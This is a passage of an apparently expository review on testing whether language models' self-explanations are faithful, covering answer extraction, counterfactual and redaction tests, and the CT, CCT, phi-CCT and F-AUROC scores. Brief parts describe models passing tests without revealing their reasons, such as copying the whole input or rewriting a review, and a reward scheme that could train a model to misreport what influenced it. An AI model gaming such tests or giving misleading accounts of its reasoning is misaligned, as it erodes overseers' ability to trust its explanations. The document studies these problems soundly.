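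They checked the explanation in two ways. Translating the ordinals back into letters gave a predicted score of 83.4%, and rerunning the model with a clearer prompt gave 83.9%, the highest in the group. Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 of 60,389 answers to the faulty prompt. Because the error affected mainly one model, it distorted the ranking and could easily have been mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

### Scores that held up

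Better answer extraction doesn't always change a ranking. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compares models in Korean and English. Its first parser found no answer in 98% of Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies. An improved parser brought the failure rate below 15% for every model, but the rankings within each category of questions hardly changed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, offers broader counter-evidence. It compared its scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions from GPQA, with those that eight developers had published or endorsed for their best models. GPT-5 scored 84.5% in Epoch's runs, compared with a published 85.7%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 71.7%, compared with 71.5%. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

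The scores matched even though evaluators don't use a standard prompt. Epoch AI reviewed four popular evaluation programs and found that their instructions differed and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, which was within the variation it saw when it repeated a single set-up.

This is good evidence that the exact wording of the prompt matters little for modern reasoning models on a simple multiple-choice test. It is weaker evidence about extraction, because programs for GPQA Diamond typically all use a regex to find the letter in the model's written reply. Epoch AI didn't compare that letter with the most likely letter before the model started reasoning. It compared only average accuracy, which can match even when many decisions differ. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points,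 the comparison would probably miss a true difference of less than about four to six points. There are also exceptions, such as the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% while Epoch measured 55% and couldn't determine why.

### The same model through an API and a chatbot

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, September 2026) reports a gap between API and chatbot scores that extraction can explain only in small part. Researchers usually test models through an API, which lets a program send requests to a model, whereas most people use a chatbot website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent identical prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using nine benchmarks and repeating each question five times.

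Accuracy averaged 3.4 points higher through the API than in the chatbots. Results were also more consistent through the API, where two runs on the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the chatbots. The largest gap on an ordinary question-answering benchmark was on WinoGrande, where the model works out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT.

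Wang and colleagues stripped the websites' formatting and extracted answers from all replies with the same process, mostly a combination of regexes and GPT-4o-mini. A shared process can still make more errors on one side of a comparison, for example when the prompt affects how many replies can be parsed, so its error rate matters.

The scoring process failed to produce a score for only 71 of 102,048 replies. One of the researchers read 1,280 replies that it had scored as wrong or unreadable, taken from the worst run in each condition, and found 17 extraction errors (1.3%). Roughly 15% of chatbot answers were scored as wrong, so correcting errors at that rate would raise the chatbots' average by about 0.2 points. Even if all 17 errors came from the chatbot side, the increase would be only about 0.4 points, a small part of the 3.4-point gap. The researcher found no errors in 199 WinoGrande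 replies.

Nobody reviewed the replies that the process had scored as correct, so the check would have missed any undeserved credit given to the API. But undeserved credit would have to be common, and much more common for the API, to produce a gap of this size.

The gap more likely arises because the two routes produce different replies. Companies add hidden instructions to their chatbots and may serve a slightly different version of the model. To imitate the chatbots, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of those instructions to their API requests, but the average absolute gap across five systems only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature didn't close the gap either.

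A faithfulness test should get the decision and the explanation through the same interface. If a researcher copies an explanation from ChatGPT and then tests altered questions through the API, a change in the answer may come from switching to the API rather than from altering the question. Using the same parser on both replies wouldn't fix this.

### One dataset, different decisions

LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores from the original code and the Harness differ by 15 points, so the two programs recorded different answers for the model on at least about 15% of the questions. Two papers that used different programs can therefore both report testing LLaMA-65B's explanations on MMLU but have studied different decisions.

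One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. Suppose the letter reading gives A, that the crisis damaged support for the American economic model, and the full-answer reading gives C, that it increased support for American leadership. The second paper compares the model's explanation with C, so if the explanation argues for A, there is the same mismatch as in the loan example. If the paper instead asks the model to explain why it chose C, it will get a different explanation.

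To make such results comparable, a paper needs to state the exact prompt, the version of the evaluation program, the rule for reading the answer, and what happens when that rule finds no answer. Hugging Face identified the exact version of all three programs in the MMLU dispute, and Mai and Liang published every raw prompt and reply. With the raw replies, another researcher can apply a different rule and count how many decisions change. To allow those decisions to be compared with the letter probabilities, the original tester has to save the probabilities during the run.

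## Asking for the decision in a separate classification prompt

A tester who doesn't want to search a long reply for the decision can ask for it separately. In a new conversation, the tester gives the model the input and asks for only the label, with no explanation. The reply is usually one word, so the tester can extract the label with a simple rule, and the method works even when a company hides the model's probabilities. The drawback is that the decision and the explanation come from different prompts.

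### A CV edited by the model

Several recent studies adapt a protocol that Madsen and colleagues published in 2024. In their example, the user shows Llama 2 70B a CV and asks whether the candidate suits a senior software engineering job, yes or no. The CV lists a bachelor's degree in biology, and the model answers "No". The user then asks for an edit of at most five words that would make the model answer "Yes". The model changes the degree to a BSc in computer science.

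The edited CV is the explanation. It is a counterfactual, an altered input meant to change the decision, and it implies that the biology degree was the reason for the rejection. To test this, the tester pastes the edited CV into a new session and repeats the original question. The model answers "Yes", so the explanation passes. A second "No" would have shown that changing the degree was not enough.

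The worked examples from the main experiments use separate sessions for the original label, the explanation and the check. The model therefore doesn't see its label when it writes the explanation, but it gets a hint because the prompt asks it, for example, to make a negative review positive. Another version of the prompt asks the model only to reverse the current sentiment, so it has to judge the sentiment again.

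### What each kind of explanation must do to pass

The classification prompt stays the same before and after the alteration. For film reviews, it asks for the sentiment, warns that some words may be redacted, and allows the replies "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown". Madsen and colleagues use it to test three kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | What the model writes | What the tester submits for the check | Condition for a pass |
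|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The input, edited to reverse the label | The edited input | The model gives the opposite label |
| Feature attribution | A list of the words it needs for the decision | The input with a placeholder for each listed word | The model cannot classify the text |
| Redaction | The input with those words already blanked out | The redacted input | The model cannot classify the text |

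Some explanations pass too easily. One reviewer called a film the worst they had seen in a long time. Llama 2 was told to make as few edits as possible, but it rewrote the whole review and called the film a must-see. The new session returned "positive", so the explanation passed, although a complete rewrite doesn't show which words led to "negative". A model could also pass the redaction test by blanking out the entire text, but Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

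In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) largely closed this loophole by allowing the model, in most experiments, to list, redact or change only one word.

### Results from older models

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2 (7B and 70B), Falcon (7B and 40B) and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. The test sets contained 25,000 film reviews (IMDB), 1,000 simple puzzles about where people are (bAbI-1), 600 questions about short stories (MCTest) and 277 questions about whether a statement follows from a paragraph (RTE).

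No kind of explanation worked for every model and dataset. Counterfactuals from Llama 2 and Mistral passed consistently only on film reviews, and Falcon's did badly on every dataset. Llama 2 70B was good at listing the necessary words only on RTE and bAbI-1. On film reviews, Mistral 7B was far better at listing them than any other model, while Falcon 40B did best with redaction. Rewording the prompts, for instance by asking how a human would classify the text, made little difference for Llama 2 70B.

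Doi and colleagues give exact figures for a similar check on Tulu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2. Their model explained its answer in the same session, and they ran the check in a new one. They used a looser condition, under which an explanation passes if the label changes. These are the pass rates for one-word explanations from the 13B model before any extra training:

| Task | Attribution | Redaction | Counterfactual |
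|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 14.0% | 11.0% | 30.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17.7% | 31.7% | 24.3% |
| Topic of news items | 18.5% | 14.9% | 4.9% |

The one-word limit explains part of these low rates. For 1,000 tweets, Doi and colleagues searched for the word whose redaction most reduced the probability of the model's answer. Redacting that word changed the label only 30.4% of the time, while redacting the word the model named changed it 13.4% of the time. With two possible labels, hardly any other single word could have done better, so a sensible benchmark for the model's attribution score on tweets is about 30%, not 100%. Training the model to name the most influential words raised its score on new tweets from 14.0% to 25.5%.

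### Why the prompt offers "unknown"

A feature attribution or redaction explanation passes only if the model can't classify the text that remains after the important words are removed. If the prompt allowed only "positive" and "negative", a model that followed instructions would have to choose one, and hardly any of these explanations could pass.

Counting any change of label as a pass doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model answers "positive" whenever it can't tell. Redacting the decisive words then changes every "negative" to "positive" and leaves every "positive" unchanged. If the two labels were equally common, half the explanations pass, only because their original label was "negative".

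In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT film reviews with words removed. It sometimes refused to answer, so they told it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. This produces more labels, but some of them may be guesses. Madsen and colleagues instead let the model decline to answer, and they treat this as useful evidence.

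A model offered "unknown" as an answer might choose it whenever it sees several placeholders, whichever words are missing. In one example, Llama 2 had to judge whether a news paragraph supported the claim that Hotmail had raised its storage to 250MB. It listed eight words or phrases as necessary, including Google, Yahoo and Lycos. With seven of the eight replaced by placeholders, it answered "unknown" and the explanation passed, even though the names of Hotmail's rivals were probably irrelevant to the claim.

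A tester can check for this by redacting the same number of randomly chosen words. If the model answers "unknown" 70% of the time when the listed words are redacted and 60% of the time when random ones are, the explanations deserve little credit. Madsen and colleagues found that the instruction about redacted words hardly affected Llama 2 70B's accuracy on the original inputs, but this doesn't show that individual decisions stayed the same or how the model treats redacted text.

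Some models make the opposite mistake. In their position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may still predict a sentiment after all the sentiment words are removed, because it relies on knowledge from its training. They regard this as possible evidence that an explanation naming those words is unfaithful. The prediction shows that the words weren't necessary, but they may still have contributed to the original decision. For example, if a review contains the word "awful" and names a film that the model associates with bad reviews, either could be enough for the model to answer "negative".

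The tester also has to decide in advance how to count a "neutral" answer. A review with all its opinions blanked out might reasonably look neutral, which is different from being impossible to classify.

### Which items and replies count

Madsen and colleagues keep only the items that the model classified correctly. Without this filter, an explanation could pass the check without explaining anything. For example, if the model labels a positive review negative and the tester asks for an edit that makes the review negative, the model can return it unchanged and then classify it as negative again.

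This happens because the target is the opposite of the correct label, not of the model's decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asks for the opposite of the label the model predicted, so an unchanged text should fail and wrong answers can stay in the test. That seems better, since users also need to understand a model's mistakes.

Filtering by correctness also makes models harder to compare, because each is tested on a different set of items. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the remaining items may contain more of one label than another. The filter could also keep different items if the first decision were read from letter probabilities instead of text.

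Madsen and colleagues also discard refusals, which can change the score a lot. Suppose a tester asks a model for 200 explanations, but only 100 lead to usable answers, and 80 of those pass. The pass rate is 80% of the explanations the tester could check, but only 40% of all requests.

The choice can reverse a ranking. Another model with 190 usable cases and 114 passes would score 60% if the tester discards refusals, which is worse than the first model, and 57% if the tester counts them, which is better.

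Doi and colleagues exclude explanations that break the instructions, such as a list of three words when the prompt asked for one. They argue that these explanations show a failure to follow instructions rather than unfaithfulness. The argument is fair as long as readers can see how many cases remain, and the paper reports those numbers.

During the check, a model may respond to the redacted text by writing that it can't judge the sentiment from what remains. This means the same as "unknown" and should count as a pass, but a refusal to discuss the topic should not. If the tester discards both, the results will omit some explanations that should have passed.

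### When the separate prompt measures a different decision

The main objection to a separate prompt is that it may produce a different decision from the one the model explained. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation requires a decision made separately from the explanation, but that asking for an explanation may influence the decision. They cite studies in which asking for an explanation lowered accuracy, and another in which adding "Please answer this question" could also lower it.

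How far this objection applies depends on when the model reads the request for an explanation. Let $x$ be the input and the question, $g$ the request for an explanation, and $e$ the explanation itself. The probability of answer $a$ is then:

$$\text{separate prompt:}\quad P(a \mid x)$$

$$\text{answer, then explanation, in one reply:}\quad P(a \mid x, g)$$

$$\text{explanation, then answer:}\quad \sum_e P(e \mid x, g)\,P(a \mid x, g, e)$$

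When a single reply gives the answer before the explanation, the explanation can't affect the answer, but the request for an explanation can, because the model reads the request before answering. The hiring example avoids this problem by asking for the explanation in a later message. The model first answers after reading only the CV and the question, as it would in a separate prompt, so greedy decoding should produce the same answer in both cases. The objection is therefore much stronger against tests that ask for the answer and the explanation together.

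Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT label a review and rate the importance of every word in it from −1 to 1, all in a single reply. They tried both orders, with the ratings first and with the label first. ChatGPT's explanations scored about as well on faithfulness measures as those from two established methods that remove words and measure how the output changes, although ChatGPT's often highlighted different words.

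When the model explains before it decides, it also produces new ratings for an altered review before labeling it. The decisions before and after the alteration then follow different explanations, and either explanation could have influenced the decision that followed it. A separate classification prompt keeps explanations out of both decisions, but it may not reproduce an original answer that came after an explanation.

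*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* gives an idea of how much written reasoning can change answers. These are average accuracies for GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and Mistral 7B:

| Task | Direct answer | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 51.6% | 80.6% |
| Spotting the sarcastic sentence | 56.6% | 75.2% |
| Judging causes in a short story | 58.7% | 64.8% |
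| Everyday knowledge | 76.0% | 75.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 59.3% | 59.1% |

On Boolean expressions, the two prompts must have produced different answers in at least 29% of cases on average. If the explanation comes from a reply with reasoning and the decision from an answer-only prompt, the explanation will often be for a different answer than the decision. Many answers could also have changed in the last two rows, even though the accuracies are nearly equal. This evidence is indirect because the comparison measures accuracy under the two prompts, not faithfulness.

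A tester can check for the problem by running the separate prompt on the unaltered input and comparing its answer with the answer the explanation justifies. If the two answers differ, the explanation is about another decision, and the tester should report the item separately. This check takes at most one short query per item.

### What a fresh session prevents

Asking for the new decision in the original conversation would keep the context in which the model wrote its explanation. But the model might then give the label the user had just requested, or repeat its earlier label to stay consistent, so the label would depend on the conversation as well as on the edited text.

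*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that a model's decision on a counterfactual it had written changed significantly depending on whether the original decision and the instructions were still in the conversation. This is direct evidence that how a tester obtains a decision affects a faithfulness test, because the explanation passes if the model gives the counterfactual the target label and fails otherwise. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) accordingly treats a new context window as essential.

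A model can hardly explain a particular answer without access to it, so using a fresh session for the classification doesn't mean the model should write its explanation in one too. For this reason, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* includes a condition in which the model classifies the text and writes the counterfactual in the same conversation.

A fresh session removes the earlier messages, but the edited text is still the model's own writing. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such text may contain patterns that the model favours. The model could then pass the test without revealing its reasons. They also note that removing a comma can change an answer, and that answers can vary between runs of the same prompt.

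Given these problems, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to ask whether explanations help people act, as well as whether they are faithful. For example, a model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so faithfulness tests are still necessary.

### Classifying from the explanation instead of the input

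The protocol of Madsen and colleagues suits explanations that list words or edit the input. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* adapts it to free-text explanations by altering the explanation and leaving the question unchanged:

1. The model reads the question and its own explanation, then chooses an answer or "unknown".
2. It edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer.
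3. In a new session, it reads the question with the edited explanation and answers again. The original explanation passes if the model gives the intended new answer.

In this test, the model gives both answers with an explanation in the prompt, so a pass shows that it follows an explanation it is given. A model could have reached its original answer for an unrelated reason, invented an explanation and still passed, because the edited explanation openly supports another answer. A model that knows that 3! is 6 might also ignore an edited explanation that gives 8, and so fail even if its original explanation described the calculation correctly.

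The study also scores explanations for answers that the model did not originally give. It aimed to find good solved examples for prompts, so it selected questions that the model had first answered wrongly and had the model write new explanations for the correct answers. This makes sense for finding solved examples, but a high score for such an explanation is weak evidence of why the model gave its original answer.

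The study compared this test with a composite score that averages three other checks: whether questions generated from the explanation can be answered from it, whether rewriting the explanation changes the model's answer, and whether the model detects when important words are missing. The study counted explanations with composite scores in the top quarter as faithful, and the two methods disagreed on about half of the explanations.

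Some of that disagreement could come from the cut-off. If one method passes a quarter of the explanations and the other passes three quarters, they must disagree on at least half. The result shows that two tests that obtain answers in similar ways can give very different results. Because both methods use new sessions, it doesn't show what effect a new session has.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

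Prediction-based tests measure whether an explanation helps an observer, either a person or another model, predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) has the observer make two predictions about a related question:

$$\hat{y}^{(1)} = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}^{(2)} = P(x, y, e, x')$$

Here $P$ is the observer, $x$ the original input, $y$ the model's answer, $e$ its explanation, and $x'$ the same passage with a different question. The correct prediction is $y' = M(x')$, the answer that the same model $M$ gives to $x'$. The model doesn't receive $e$ when it answers $x'$, so $e$ can't influence $y'$.

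Mayne and colleagues measure the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors, so the normalised gain is 25%. Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain some information about a model that an outsider lacks.

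Mayne and colleagues score the predictions against a single answer from the model for each related case. They randomly vary whether the model gives its answer or its explanation first, so that one order doesn't determine the overall result. But the two answers in a pair may come from different orders, so a change between them could reflect the order as well as the altered feature, such as the patient's age. The main findings held when the researchers varied the prompts.

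*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares reasoning written before an answer with explanations written after it. It uses yes/no questions that require background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. An observer model predicted the answers to follow-up questions, and its predictions were scored against the answers the explained model gave. Reasoning improved a weaker observer's accuracy by 30.2 points, and later explanations improved it by 31.5. For a stronger observer, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. The order hardly affected how useful the explanations were, but these figures don't measure whether reasoning before answering changed the answers.

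Prediction-based tests still depend on answer extraction, because a misread answer gives the observer the wrong target. Suppose an observer predicts 80% of yes/no answers correctly without explanations and 85% with them, and the tester records the wrong target in a random 10% of cases. The measured accuracies become

$$0.80 \times 0.90 + 0.20 \times 0.10 = 0.74 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.85 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

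The normalised gain falls from 25% to about 15%, although the explanations and predictions are the same. Errors that depend on the question could distort the result in either direction. For instance, if a parser tends to record the original answer again for the related question, observers who always predict that the model's answer won't change will score too high.

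## Counting changed labels or measuring shifts in probability

The tests described so far record each decision as a label, so an alteration either changes the decision or doesn't. A tester who can see the answers' probabilities can also measure how far the alteration moved them. Researchers have scored the same explanations both ways, providing direct evidence of how much the choice of measure affects measured faithfulness.

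### The Counterfactual Test

Atanasova and colleagues call their word-insertion test the Counterfactual Test (CT). In one example, inserting "blue" changed a decision about a man in a suit. They trained a second model, the editor, to propose words likely to change the label. For comparison, they also inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. Both methods tried four candidates at each of four positions. An explanation fails if the inserted words change the label and the explanation contains none of them.

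Let $F_i$ be 1 if insertion $i$ flips the label and 0 if it doesn't. Let $M_i$ be 1 if the explanation written after the insertion mentions the inserted word. Later work usually states the score as the share of flips that the explanations mention:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{\sum_i F_i M_i}{\sum_i F_i}$$

Atanasova and colleagues reported failures instead, both as a share of flips and as a share of all items. These are the results for one of their models on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another:

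| Inserted words | Items with a flip | Flips with no mention | Failures among all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.85% | 60.39% | 23.46% |
| From the editor | 56.70% | 46.12% | 26.15% |

The explanations look worse with random words in the third column, but worse with the editor's words in the last column. The editor found more flips, so there were more cases in which an explanation could fail.

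The test is still in use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, uses it to measure faithfulness, with 20 insertions per item.

### Measuring the size of the shift

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues raised two objections to CT. It considers only words that change the model's answer, so it never checks whether explanations leave out words that had no effect. It also treats a word that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as important, but not a word that raises it from 1% to 49%.

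Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), measures impact by the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before the insertion, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|P_i(a) - Q_i(a)\right|$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $a$. Any probability that one answer loses goes to other answers, so the sum counts every shift twice and the formula halves it. The distance is 0 if no probabilities changed and 1 if all the probability moved to answers that had none before.

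CCT is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. With bars for averages over all insertions, the formula is:

$$\text{CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(S, M) = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(M_i - \bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar M)^2}}$$

The maximum score is 1. A score of 0 means that words with a large impact appear in explanations no more often than words with a small impact.

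CCT needs the probability of every answer, which companies often don't provide. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, therefore proposed phi-CCT, which puts the flip in place of the shift:

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \operatorname{corr}(F, M)$$

The name comes from the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes/no variables.

### Two insertions, three scores

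Suppose a model chooses between classes A and B. One insertion lowers the probability of A from 0.95 to 0.55, and another lowers it from 0.52 to 0.48. The first distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.95-0.55| + |0.05-0.45|\right) = 0.40$$

and the second, by the same calculation, is 0.04.

| | First insertion | Second insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.95 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.48 |
| Size of the shift | 0.40 | 0.04 |
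| Label | Stays A | Flips from A to B |
| CT | Doesn't count | Explanation should mention the word |
| CCT | Large impact | Small impact |
| phi-CCT | No impact | Impact |

If the explanations mention only the first word, CT is 0, phi-CCT is −1 and CCT is +1. If they mention only the second, CT is 1, phi-CCT is +1 and CCT is −1. A correlation over two items is always −1 or +1 unless one of the variables is constant, but the tests still differ on which word the explanations should mention.

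Two examples from Llama 2 70B in the 2024 paper by Siegel and colleagues show the same disagreement. In one, the model had to pick the sentence that violates common sense, and it gave "cars are the only way to get around" a probability of 91.3%. Adding "Grey" to the start of the other sentence, "cars are a useful mode of transportation", lowered that probability to 49.6% and changed the label. In the other example, the model had to say where a business restaurant is likely to be. Adding "halal" lowered the probability of "business sector" from 84.6% to 41.9%, but the label didn't change because the next answer, "mall", reached only 34.7%.

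The shift was 0.42 for "Grey" and 0.43 for "halal", and both explanations mentioned the inserted word. The first explanation passes CT, and the second is excluded from it. Under phi-CCT, the mention of "halal" counts as a false alarm, although the word had slightly more impact than "Grey".

### Copying the whole input

An explanation that repeats the entire input always mentions the inserted word, so a model can get a perfect CT score by copying. It can do this even if it picks its labels at random. The 2025 paper by Siegel and colleagues uses this case to prove that CT can reach its maximum when mentions have no relation to impact. For CCT and phi-CCT, they prove that the expected score in such a case tends to 0 as the number of items grows. (If every explanation mentions the word, $M_i$ never varies and the formula divides by zero, so the tester has to set the score to 0 or report none.)

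Real explanations can come close to copying. Llama 2 70B, answering before it explained, had these results in the 2024 paper:

| Dataset | Flips with no mention | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| ECQA: everyday-knowledge questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE: which sentence violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations are the most faithful of the three by CT and the least faithful by CCT. They tend to repeat the question for each option, as the one about the halal restaurant did, so they mention most inserted words whether or not the words mattered.

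CCT differs from CT in two ways. It includes the insertions that didn't cause a flip, and it measures impact by degree. This reversal alone therefore doesn't show that probabilities are better than labels. Phi-CCT makes only the first change, so comparing all three scores separates the effects of the two changes.

### How well labels replace probabilities

Siegel and colleagues made that comparison in a 2025 study of 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of the same three datasets. They varied explanation length, whether the prompt contained example explanations, and whether the model answered or explained first. Across these settings, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in CCT, while CT accounted for 9%.

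This is direct evidence that labels can replace probabilities in this test. Nearly all of the difference between CT and CCT comes from including the insertions that didn't change the label.

The two correlations agree because borderline cases are rare. Most random words hardly change the probabilities, and a large shift usually flips the label. Suppose a test has 49 insertions that flip the label with a shift of 0.80, all of which the explanations mention, and 49 that leave the label unchanged with a shift of 0.02, which the explanations never mention. Adding the two insertions from the earlier example, of which only the first is mentioned, gives a phi-CCT of 0.96 and a CCT of 0.99, compared with −1 and +1 for those two insertions alone.

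The 92% therefore describes agreement between experimental settings, not between individual items. Each setting contributes one pair of scores, which summarises thousands of insertions. Even between settings, the unexplained 8% of the variance corresponds to a typical error of about 28% of CCT's standard deviation. If that standard deviation were 0.10, the error would be about 0.03, which could reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

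The finding is also narrower than a comparison between probabilities and text, because both scores come from the model's class probabilities, with the most probable class taken as the label. A label parsed from a long reply might not work as well, since text and first-token answers can disagree on many questions. The comparison also can't include the study's seven proprietary models, because CCT needs class probabilities and those models were available only through interfaces.

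### Why explaining first leaves few intermediate shifts

When a model explains before it answers, the answer's probability depends on the explanation. A model may give approving and denying a loan similar probabilities before it starts writing, but once it has written that the applicant owes too much, the probability of denial is close to 1.

An insertion then hardly changes the probabilities if the new explanation argues for the same answer, but moves nearly all the probability if the explanation argues for another. Siegel and colleagues accordingly found fewer intermediate shifts in this order. If every shift were exactly 0 or 1, $S_i$ would equal $F_i$ and CCT would be identical to phi-CCT.

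This also changes what a large shift means. Suppose an inserted word lowers the probability of approving a loan from 0.55 to 0.45 when the model answers immediately. When the model explains first, the same word might change the explanation from supporting approval to opposing it, and lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.03. The shift is 0.10 when the model answers immediately and 0.95 when it explains first, even though the word was no more persuasive in the second case.

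### Removing objects from pictures

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) extends both tests to models that take images as well as text. An editing program removes one object, such as a backpack, from a picture, and another model judges whether the explanations mention the object. The study tested eight models on 2,841 pairs of pictures from A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs, and 2,466 pairs from SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from a picture.

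Its version of CT divides by all $N$ items instead of by the flips:

$$\text{vCT} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i F_i(1-M_i)$$

When Qwen3.5-9B answered before explaining on A-OKVQA, removing the object flipped 313 of its 2,841 answers. Its explanations mentioned the object in 181 of those cases, leaving 132 failures and a score of 0.954. If they had never mentioned the object, the score would still have been 0.890. Because flips are rare, scores bunch near the top of the scale. Among the flips alone, the explanations mentioned the object only 58% of the time.

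The image version of CCT, called vCCT, doesn't have this problem. The published counts of flips and mentions are also enough to calculate phi-CCT for every model, which gives a second comparison between labels and probabilities. These are averages over the eight models:

| Score | A-OKVQA, answer first | A-OKVQA, explanation first | SNLI-VE, answer first | SNLI-VE, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
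| vCT | 0.951 | 0.930 | 0.949 | 0.895 |
| vCCT | 0.303 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.129 |
| phi-CCT, from the counts | 0.229 | 0.190 | 0.205 | 0.125 |

vCCT and phi-CCT are almost equal when the explanation comes first, as they should be if intermediate shifts in probability are rare. But vCCT is clearly higher than phi-CCT when the answer comes first.

By both scores, explanations are more faithful when the model answers first, for every model on both datasets. The average advantage is larger with probabilities than with labels, at 0.103 versus 0.039 on A-OKVQA and 0.135 versus 0.080 on SNLI-VE. Part of the advantage under vCCT comes from intermediate shifts, which hardly occur when the model explains first, so a tester comparing the two orders should report both scores.

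Some of the flips may also have nothing to do with the missing object. When the researchers had the program redraw 500 SNLI-VE pictures without removing anything, Qwen3.5-9B's answers still flipped 3.6% of the time when it answered first and 8.0% when it explained first. With an object removed, the rates were 9.4% and 13.8%. Side effects of the editing could therefore account for more than half of the flips when the model explained first. In those cases, an explanation that doesn't mention the object would be wrongly marked as a failure.

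### Rare flips and the F-AUROC score

Rare flips also affect phi-CCT. Let $h$ be the share of flips that explanations mention, which is the same as CT, and let $f$ be the share of insertions without a flip that they mention. If $k$ is the number of flips divided by the number of non-flips, then

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(h-f)}{\sqrt{(hk+f)\,\big((1-h)k+1-f\big)}}$$

Suppose explanations mention 80% of the inserted words that change the model's label and 20% of those that don't. Their Phi-CCT score is 0.60 if half of the insertions change the label, but 0.17 if only 1.4% do, as happened with Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE.

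When flips are this rare, most mentions are false alarms, so phi-CCT favours explanations that mention few words. CCT has a similar bias. Qwen 2.5 72B appeared more faithful under both scores when prompted for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones.

To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues proposed F-AUROC. The tester asks for explanations at five levels of detail, from very concise to very comprehensive, including one with no instruction about length. Each level gives a point with $f$ on the horizontal axis and $h$ on the vertical axis. F-AUROC is the area of the smallest convex shape that contains these points and the corners (0,0), (1,1) and (1,0). It ranges from 0.5, when mentions carry no information about impact, to 1.

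With a single point above the diagonal, the area is $(1+h-f)/2$. The explanations in the example therefore score 0.80 whether 50% or 1.4% of the insertions flip the label. F-AUROC needs only labels, so the study could also apply it to models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Within each family, larger models scored higher.

Misread labels can still distort the score, however. If 3% of replies are misread each time, as in the earlier parsing example, 5.8% of unchanged decisions can look like flips. If only 1.4% of decisions really flip, false flips outnumber real ones by about four to one. Assuming that the errors are unrelated to the explanations and hide no real flips, the share of recorded flips that the explanations mention would fall from 80% to about 32%, and the single-point F-AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.56, even with the same model and explanations.

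### When each item counts

Agreement between average scores is less reassuring when each item has its own consequences, as in training. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used label flips to set the rewards for training Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The model received a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that flipped the label or left out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The insertions were either random words or phrases suggesting that the user favoured a particular answer. Training raised phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to as much as 0.691 on datasets not used in training.

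This reward treats borderline cases the same way as phi-CCT. In the earlier example, the model would earn the reward by leaving out the inserted word that moved the probability by 0.40 and mentioning the one that moved it by 0.04. A few such cases hardly change an average score, but each one trains the model to give a misleading account of what influenced it. Basing the reward on the size of the shift would avoid this, at least for models whose probabilities are available during training.

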